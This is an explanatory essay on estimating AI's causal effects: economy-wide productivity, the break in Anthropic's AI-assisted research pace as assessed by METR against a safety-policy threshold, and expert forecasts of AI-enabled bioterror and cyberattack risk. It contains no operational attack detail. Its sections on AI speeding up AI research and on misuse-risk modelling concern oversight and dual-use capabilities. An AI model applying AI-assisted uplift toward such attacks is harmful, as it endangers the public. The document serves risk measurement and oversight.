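Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with different readings of the evidence and got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68. According to a text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Cerutti and colleagues expect 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in a 2025 study. In 2025, Anthropic used chat transcripts to estimate a total gain of roughly 17%, which would be about 1.6 points a year if it took a decade to arrive. The highest of these figures is more than twenty times the lowest.

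Genre and Parpais (2026) report that about two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees use generative AI, and that 31% of those users, or about 21% of all firms in that size group, have already seen productivity gains. This result doesn't show how large the gains were, so the cost savings used here are hypothetical. If the firms that gained produce 21% of output and AI has cut their costs by 3%, the gain so far is about 0.6%, nearly as much as Acemoglu expected in ten years. If AI has cut their costs by 1%, the gain is 0.2%.

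The formula can also be wrong when its inputs are right. It leaves out new products, any benefit from doing more of the work that AI has made cheaper, and any later benefits from AI speeding up scientific research. It can also overstate the gain, because time saved on a task raises productivity only if people do something useful with it. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, but the value of those tasks is unknown.

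### When productivity beats the forecast

Suppose a government forecast productivity growth of 1.5% and the actual figure was 2.3%. The extra 0.8 points could have come from AI, but there are several other explanations, so the gap is not a reliable measure of AI's contribution.

Forecasts are often wrong. If their errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, growth will beat the forecast by at least that much about one year in six, even if AI has no effect. In 2020, for example, American productivity jumped partly because the pandemic put many low-paid people out of work, which raised the average output of those who remained. The forecast may also already include some of AI's effect. If forecasters had added 0.2 points for AI, the gap between forecast and outcome would leave out those 0.2 points.

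Statistical agencies also revise their figures, which can change measured productivity even when nobody works differently. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the country had 911,000 fewer jobs that March than previously reported, a difference of 0.6%. If estimates of output and of hours per job stay the same, a revision of that size raises measured productivity by 0.6%. Revisions to output can also erase a measured gain.

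Building AI adds to output before anyone benefits from using it. A new data centre counts as investment in the year it is built, even if it later stands idle. US investment in software and databases has grown 2.5-fold over the past decade, according to the BIS text. Extra equipment also raises output per hour. In a standard calculation, if capital accounts for 35% of income and an AI building boom makes capital per hour grow 2 points faster, productivity grows 0.7 points faster. Imported chips add less to output at first, because the statistics subtract imports. Whether any of this counts as AI's effect depends on which effect is being estimated. The boom would not have happened without AI, but some of the money would then have gone to other investments, and the boom is little evidence of whether AI makes accountants or nurses more productive.

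The gains from a new technology may arrive years after the technology itself. Firms first have to train staff and reorganise work, which takes time and produces little measured output. Measured productivity can therefore understate true productivity in the early years and overstate it later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. So a weak year is poor evidence that AI isn't helping, and a strong year may partly reflect delayed gains from investments in older software.

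More years of data would help, but the number needed depends on the size of the effect. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and are unrelated from year to year, an effect of 0.68 points a year would take about six years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. An effect of 0.07 points a year would take more than 500 years.

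## When does a break in a trend show that AI caused it?

An AI company that does research with its own models has no twin that does without them, and its rivals use AI for research too. To estimate how much AI has sped the company up, researchers usually compare it with its own past, using an interrupted time series. They fit a line to the data from before a chosen date, extend it past that date, and count the departure from it as the effect of whatever changed. The usual equation is

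score = *a* + *b* × months + *c* × after + *d* × months since the date

where "after" is 0 before the date and 1 from then on, and "months since the date" stays at 0 until the date arrives. The old slope is *b*, any one-off jump is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*.

Suppose the score of a company's best model on a capability index rises by 1 point a month, from 120 to 140 over 20 months. At that pace, the score would reach 152 a year later. If it actually reaches 164, the company has gained 24 points in a year instead of 12, so its pace has doubled. It is also 12 months ahead of trend, because reaching 164 at the old pace would have taken another year.

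One model ahead of trend isn't enough to tell whether the slope has changed. If a company's pace doubles from one point a month to two, it will be 7 points above the old line after seven months, but a single jump of 7 points would put it in the same place. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but its practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is good evidence of a departure from the trend in one skill, but we need results from later models to tell whether the lead keeps growing.

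Extending the old line also assumes that whatever drove the old trend would have continued. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in computing power may have driven this. In the paper's model, if that growth slows as OpenAI has projected, agents reach month-long tasks, at 80% reliability, about seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. By the same reasoning, faster growth in computing power could steepen the trend even if AI did no research, so the scores alone can't show what caused a change in slope.

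### Did progress speed up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested four measures of progress. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The others were the length of tasks that agents can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

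Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a line with a bend, and curves that grow ever more steeply. A flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, but it will predict badly if it has merely followed the noise, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

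Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

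Epoch links the break to reasoning models and to other changes around the same time, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Human researchers could have made all these changes without help from AI. The episode is a useful warning because the slope changed a great deal and there is an obvious explanation other than AI doing research.

The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts is growing any faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of leading AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one firm starts with revenue of 90 that triples every year, and another starts with 10 that grows tenfold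 every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though each firm's growth rate stays the same.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. If the length of the tasks agents can handle grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 at regular intervals, progress is steady when counted in doublings but accelerates when counted in hours. Epoch takes the logarithm of this measure, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

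An index made from tests becomes less precise as models approach full marks. In Epoch's mathematics index, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. On a standard question, the chance is 73% for a model one unit above that level and 98% for a model four units above it. A fifth unit adds only about one percentage point, so a large improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached this stage. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reached a similar conclusion about public models in a post on the skills that matter for AI research.

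### Anthropic since October 2025

The most detailed attempt to find a break inside one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

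The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The baseline is the company's own rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

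At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for chance under one way of analysing the data. The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty because it shows how much the estimate changes under other analysis choices. At 1.1 times the old pace, progress would have sped up so little that there would be hardly any break to explain.

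METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to their real progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they keep moving further from the earlier trend line. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

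Unreleased models are valuable evidence, but the analyst has to date them the same way as the earlier ones. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each 3 points better than the last, and releases it three months later. If the analyst uses release dates for the old models and completion dates for the new ones, the index appears to jump by 3 points when the method changes. In a series only a year long, that jump could look like a steeper slope.

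The choice of baseline period may matter more. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, roughly halfway through the baseline. Suppose a company's score rose by 1 point a month before its first reasoning model, by 2 points a month for the rest of the baseline, and by 3 points a month after the baseline ended. A straight line through the whole baseline rises by about 1.5 points a month, so the later pace looks twice as fast, but it is only one and a half times the pace in the second half of the baseline.

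All these figures describe tasks with clear answers. Epoch notes this limitation in its own results, which come mostly from programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers to such tasks automatically and train models on them directly, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's tentative answer is a majority, perhaps 80%. It believes other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models) does not explain the change.

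In METR's round figures, Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.8. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would have been 1.2. So although the pace doubled, AI made progress only about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2). If the true pace is 1.3, AI's 80% share of the increase is only 0.24.

AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers during the baseline period, as they reported in the August 2025 survey, so the baseline pace of 1.2 is not the pace of a world without AI. If AI accounted for even a tenth of that pace, the pace without it would be about 1.1. The trend break measures only what AI has added beyond its contribution in 2024 and 2025.

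Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe in general terms the important evidence it could not show.

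The redactions make the causal claim harder to check than the measurement. The change in AECI, its interval and the results of other analyses are public. But Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

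METR took no payment from Anthropic, which counts in its favour, although it did accept free use of the company's models. Outsiders who trust METR should give its judgement more weight than a company's account of itself. But the hidden evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

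### Who gets the credit for extra computing power?

Ruling out training compute still leaves research compute as a possible cause. This is the computing power researchers use to try out ideas before the company trains a full model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once research compute is counted. But if AI lets researchers produce and code up four times as many ideas, the company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them.

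He uses Greenblatt's formula:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means the total effective work of people and AI, and all the quantities start at 1. If AI quadruples labour and the company also quadruples its research compute, the pace rises to 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4.

| World | Labour | Research compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
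| No help from AI, but all the extra compute | 1 | 4 | 1.87 |
| No help from AI, and half as much compute | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| No help from AI, and no extra compute | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Help from AI, but no extra compute | 4 | 1 | 2.14 |

If the company would have bought all the extra compute without AI, the second row is the right counterfactual, and AI raised the pace from 1.87 to 4. If it bought the extra compute only because AI had made researchers so productive, the pace without AI would have been 1. AI then caused the whole increase, even though compute has nearly half the weight in the formula. The third row covers a company that would have doubled its compute without AI and quadrupled it with AI.

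Even if the company would have bought the compute anyway, no single percentage is AI's share. The labour gain accounts for 2.13 of the 3 extra units of pace (71%) if it is added after the compute gain, but only 1.14 (38%) if it is added first. Working in logarithms makes the order irrelevant and gives labour 55%, its exponent in the formula. Applying this to METR's 80% gives AI 44% and research compute 36%, so AI's share can fall below half without any change in the data.

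Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, includes Tadepalli's suggestion for reconciling the two figures, which is that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute, on the grounds that the compute became useful only once AI was there to use it. In that case METR and Tadepalli could agree on every fact and still report different shares, because they would be comparing with different worlds without AI.

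They could also disagree about the facts. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to the help it got from AI. That would be hard if each additional chip cost much more than the last, or if the company had to take chips from training models and serving customers. According to the same summary, he calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the team was now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that compute mattered a lot but doesn't show how much the company added.

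The formula is another assumption. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for other values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which Greenblatt's formula sets at 1. If σ is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, the formula becomes

pace = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ research compute)

Quadrupling labour alone would then raise the pace to 1.70 instead of 2.14. With no extra compute, the pace could never exceed 2.22, however productive the researchers became. Doubling the pace would take 11 times as much labour, compared with about 3.5 times under Greenblatt's formula.

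For a regulator considering a limit on research compute, it hardly matters whether AI was the reason for buying more, because holding compute at its old level in the example cuts the pace from 4 to 2.14 either way. A company predicting how its next model will affect the pace of research has a harder problem, because it needs to know how its own spending will respond.

Anthropic could narrow the dispute by publishing monthly figures for the computing power it has given to research since early 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how companies distribute compute, how many researchers they employ, and how much of their research spending goes on capital instead of people. It considers these figures relatively easy for companies to collect, and suggests reporting them confidentially to governments where publication would be too sensitive.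 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the allocation of compute, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Tadepalli's explanation would fail if research compute had grown no faster than before. Even if it had quadrupled, somebody would still have to find out why, perhaps from budget documents written at the time.

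### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Cotra concludes that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers' work by much more than a factor of two.

Cotra first separates the contribution of better methods from that of bigger training runs. If each used to supply half of all progress, the old pace of 1 was 0.5 from methods and 0.5 from training compute. If the total doubles to 2 and training compute still supplies 0.5, methods must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable estimate, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

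Researchers also need compute to test new methods. Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally, so the pace of finding new methods is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays the same, finding methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the higher pace, so today's figure should be higher than the one needed at the start. Cotra guesses about 10, which she calls very uncertain. A figure of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more than ten people would get done, since they get in each other's way.

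Squaring in the second step magnifies any error in the first. The table applies Cotra's method to the range of speeds that would not surprise METR, assuming that methods previously supplied half of progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration. It omits her final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace | Pace of new methods | Labour needed if research compute is unchanged | Labour needed if research compute rises equally |
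|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 1.6× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 3× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 5× |

The last column combines Tadepalli's argument with Cotra's. If Anthropic increased research compute in step with labour, doubling the overall pace requires researchers to be 3 times as productive, rather than 9. Kwa settled on a close figure, 2.5, in July after looking at Anthropic's code, though his figure was for the models of that time.

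Cotra notes that Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, close to her own figure. This supports her figure only weakly, because self-reports are unreliable and inputs that METR considers plausible could have given her anything from 3 to 25. Her calculation does show that a company whose overall progress has doubled may have changed far more than that internally, unless much of the doubling came from extra computing power.

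### A threshold at twice the old pace

The size of the break matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for it. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

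METR's baseline does not quite match the first condition, because it averages over 19 months and the policy requires the fastest sustained rate. In the invented example with slopes of 1, 2 and 3, METR's method gives a ratio of 2, while the policy's could give 1.5 if the faster half of the baseline counts as sustained and largely free of AI's help. The dispute over research compute affects the second condition. Compute that Anthropic bought because AI had made it useful is an "other input" on one reading and a result of automation on another. But the word "plausibly" makes the condition fairly easy to meet.

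In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that described its research as significantly faster because of AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

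METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since no method described here can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would have thought the company's acceleration was safely below two, when it might already have been higher.

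Part of the confusion may come from measuring Anthropic's pace against two different baselines. The August statement, as Benzinga reports it, compares the pace with what it would be without AI, while the policy's first condition compares it with the past. On METR's later figures, the company was moving at 2 times its old pace but only about 1.67 times the pace it would have had without the additional help. Someone could therefore truthfully say that Anthropic was "not yet twice as fast" as it would have been without that help, even though it was already twice as fast as in the past.

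METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had objected that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

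At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company appeared to have met it already. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration, the company could declare the threshold met without deciding whether 1.4 or 1.9 better estimated the acceleration so far.

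## Can experts estimate AI's contribution to disasters that have not happened?

Researchers could compare Anthropic's progress with its own past because they had a series of test scores for its models. There is no such series for epidemics that people start with AI's help, because none is known to have happened. A control group wouldn't help either, since there is only one world to observe and the event is rare. If the risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If AI has raised the risk to 1.5% a year, the chance is still 86%. It would take almost 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

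Trials can measure whether AI helps with part of an attack, but experts still have to judge how many people would attempt one, whether the police would stop them, and how far a disease would spread.

### One probability with the AI and one without

A conditional forecast is the probability of an event assuming something else is true. A forecaster might put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI can solve laboratory problems as well as leading virologists. Another might say 0.003% and 0.015%. Both forecasters think this AI capability would multiply the risk by 5, but because their baseline risks differ, the first expects an increase of 1.2 percentage points and the second only 0.012. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, those increases amount to an average of 1,200 and 12 additional deaths a year. A regulator weighing those deaths against AI's benefits needs to know the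 increase in percentage points.

The lower figure is often an average over futures with and without the capability, rather than a forecast for a world without it. If the forecaster thinks AI has a 10% chance of reaching the capability, her 0.3% combines a 1.5% risk if AI reaches it and a risk of about 0.17% if it doesn't (0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%). The ratio of those two risks is about 9, whereas dividing 1.5% by 0.3% gives 5.

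The higher figure also includes some risk that doesn't come from AI. If AI has become that good at virology, laboratory equipment and biological software have probably improved too, and those improvements add to the risk. To isolate AI's contribution, the forecaster would have to imagine the same improvements happening without AI.

### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Both groups estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

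| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Oddly, the experts were slightly more worried by a test score than by AI actually enabling half of non-experts to make a virus. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it may also mean that people were reacting with alarm to each scenario rather than working through its consequences.

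The safeguards included protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), a ban on releasing the weights of the most advanced models, and compulsory screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA. They lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, compared with the 0.95 points that AI added. Screening would also stop attackers who don't use AI, so the remaining 0.4% should be compared with the risk in a world with the safeguards but without AI. If that risk were 0.1%, AI would still be quadrupling it.

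Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast then implied a risk of 1.5%. But the median estimate for 2028 in the institute's next survey of forecasters was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panel was different and the definition of an epidemic was slightly broader. Still, it suggests that people react more strongly to an imagined capability than to a real one.

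### Predicting a trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results of Active Site's trial, which would soon be known. The trial found that AI gave novices no significant advantage at completing three core laboratory tasks.

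| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters all overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI, and all expected AI to help. The virologists' median forecast was 23 points too high for novices with only the internet and 35 points too high for those with AI. The superforecasters' medians were about 1 and 11 points too high, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

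The virologists look better if we judge them on AI's effect alone. Their median forecasts imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.33, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all the trial's tasks and estimated a multiplier of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range wide enough to include both forecasts. The virologists' main mistake was in estimating the counterfactual, which is how well novices would do without AI. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so this comparison is a poor reason to stop consulting virologists.

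Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and reconsidered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where a quarter of forecasters estimated 0.005% or less and another quarter estimated 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

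Forecasters also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. One possible reason is that the question covered accidental leaks as well as attacks. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3% and AI didn't affect them, the estimated risk of a deliberate outbreak would have risen from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly fourfold.

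Forecasters in one survey underestimated AI, expecting it to pass the virology test years later than it did, while those in the other overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Shifting every forecast in the same direction would therefore correct one error and worsen the other.

### Splitting an attack into steps

Researchers can divide an attack into stages and ask how AI would change each, instead of asking for one overall probability. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) does this for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started deliberately by one to five people acting alone. He estimates how many people have various levels of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would avoid being stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people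 would die.

He then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helps with planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. He estimates that the newcomers are less likely to try than trained biologists. He also assumes that graduates become twice as willing to try once success is easier, a change that no laboratory trial could measure. His 90% ranges for the annual risk are 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it.

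*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. Its baseline is a world where attackers get negligible help from AI. It estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each step of the attack.

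The invented example below shows why modest gains matter in such a model.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of passing step 1 | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of passing step 2 | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of passing step 3 | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Successful attacks a year | 1.25 | 2.59 | 2.07 |

The gain from AI is no more than 20% in any row, but the gains multiply, so successful attacks double. Errors in the estimated gains multiply too. If the true gain in each row is 10%, attacks rise by 46%, and if it is 30%, they rise by 186%.

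The error in the final estimate depends on whether the errors in the four ratios are related. Suppose each ratio is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.25 (1.5²). If the experts overestimate AI's effect at every step, none cancel out, and the product is wrong by a factor of about 5 (1.5⁴).

The steps themselves may also be related. Suppose half of attackers are skilled enough to pass all three steps and the rest can't pass any. Each step still has a 50% pass rate, but half of all attacks succeed, rather than the one in eight expected if the steps were independent. If AI raises the skilled share to 60%, successful attacks rise by 44%, including the extra attempts, instead of doubling. Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the chance of passing each step given success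 at the one before, which works if experts think that way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume their quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. Modelling the links is laborious, since ten quantities form 45 pairs.

### Agreement that proves little

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his model. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to his own. But they had read a draft containing his reasoning, and people tend to give estimates near a number they have seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Righetti acknowledges accepting some anchoring to give reviewers more information.

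His results also resemble those of the institute's 2025 survey, but the two aren't independent. He used that survey as evidence for some of his inputs, and the institute recommended his superforecasters because they had given good answers in it. Experts who read the same papers share errors even if they never meet. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 46 experts' estimates is only about as accurate as averaging two with unrelated errors. The range of forecasts narrowed after Active Site's results came out, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, and either could explain the narrowing.

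Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated AI's effect on one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used five simulated experts, each of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, as expected from five copies of one model. Both groups estimated the ransomware case, and the humans expected a far larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

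The simulated experts also produced a false effect in two of the nine cases, where AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because the model predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly because it gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. For example, if the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $5 million, with a range of $1 million to $100 million, the paper's formula, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, gives an average of about $20 million. If the estimate with AI is most likely $6 million, with a range of $3 million to $8 million, the average is under $6 million. The most likely damage has risen, but the average has fallen by about 70% because the second estimate leaves out the worst cases.

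Even careful people can interpret a vague question differently, and then neither their agreement nor their disagreement is much evidence about the risk. When Righetti asked whether a known virus could cause a new epidemic, some participants were nearly certain because viruses had caused pandemics before, although those viruses would not necessarily do so again. Many also seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures.

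### Tiny probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. We can check this with about 100 forecasts. At 0.3% we would need thousands, because 1,000 such forecasts should yield about three events, and two would be unsurprising whether the true rate were 0.3% or 0.1%. Forecasting tournaments presumably cover mostly more likely events, so a good record in them is weak evidence that someone can tell 1 in 300 from 1 in 3,000.

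Experts probably overestimate the risk of such disasters. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events, partly because an estimate of a number near zero can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Forecasters also disagree more as events get rarer. In an earlier tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, biological risk experts put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.8%. For human extinction from the same cause, the figures were 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold gap.

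Better records of past attacks would be of limited help. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, which is more than 30 times the rate of public incidents.

### Scoring what can be scored

Supporters of these methods reply that people who avoid explicit estimates still rely on hidden ones. A company that releases an AI model has already judged the risk acceptable, and a stated number at least lets critics identify the step they dispute. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that a numerical forecast can be shown to be wrong, while words like "significantly" are too vague to test. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual cyber damage and the yearly totals don't change,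 its makers have to explain the discrepancy. This check tests the forecast of total damage but can't isolate AI's share, because cyber defenders also improve. The cyber modellers themselves advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model when the whole can't be checked, for example by comparing its estimate for one step with the result of a randomised trial of that step. Such checks will become more necessary as attackers adopt AI without anyone recording it, because data on attacks without AI will then be scarce.

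Researchers can also score forecasters on nearer-term events and give more weight to those who do well. Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters on 12 resolved questions. The top 15 (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) had initially put the risk of an outbreak at a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. But the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a roughly 70-fold range. Someone who correctly predicts that novices will struggle in a laboratory may also be no better than others at estimating how many people want to start an epidemic.

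That much disagreement need not affect some decisions. If one safeguard cuts the risk by two thirds and another by one third at the same cost, the first is better whatever the starting risk. It is harder to say whether the first is worth its cost, because that depends on the starting risk. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the safeguard would prevent about three deaths a year on average at an annual risk of 0.005%, and about 670 at 1%.

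## How much of a company's profit is due to AI?

Companies publish their profits every year, but profit is harder to attribute to AI than output is. If an assistant lets a support agent solve three problems an hour instead of two, the firm gets more done whatever other firms are doing. Whether it makes more profit depends on what its rivals charge, whether they have the same assistant, and how much the firm spent on data, training and reorganisation to make the assistant useful.

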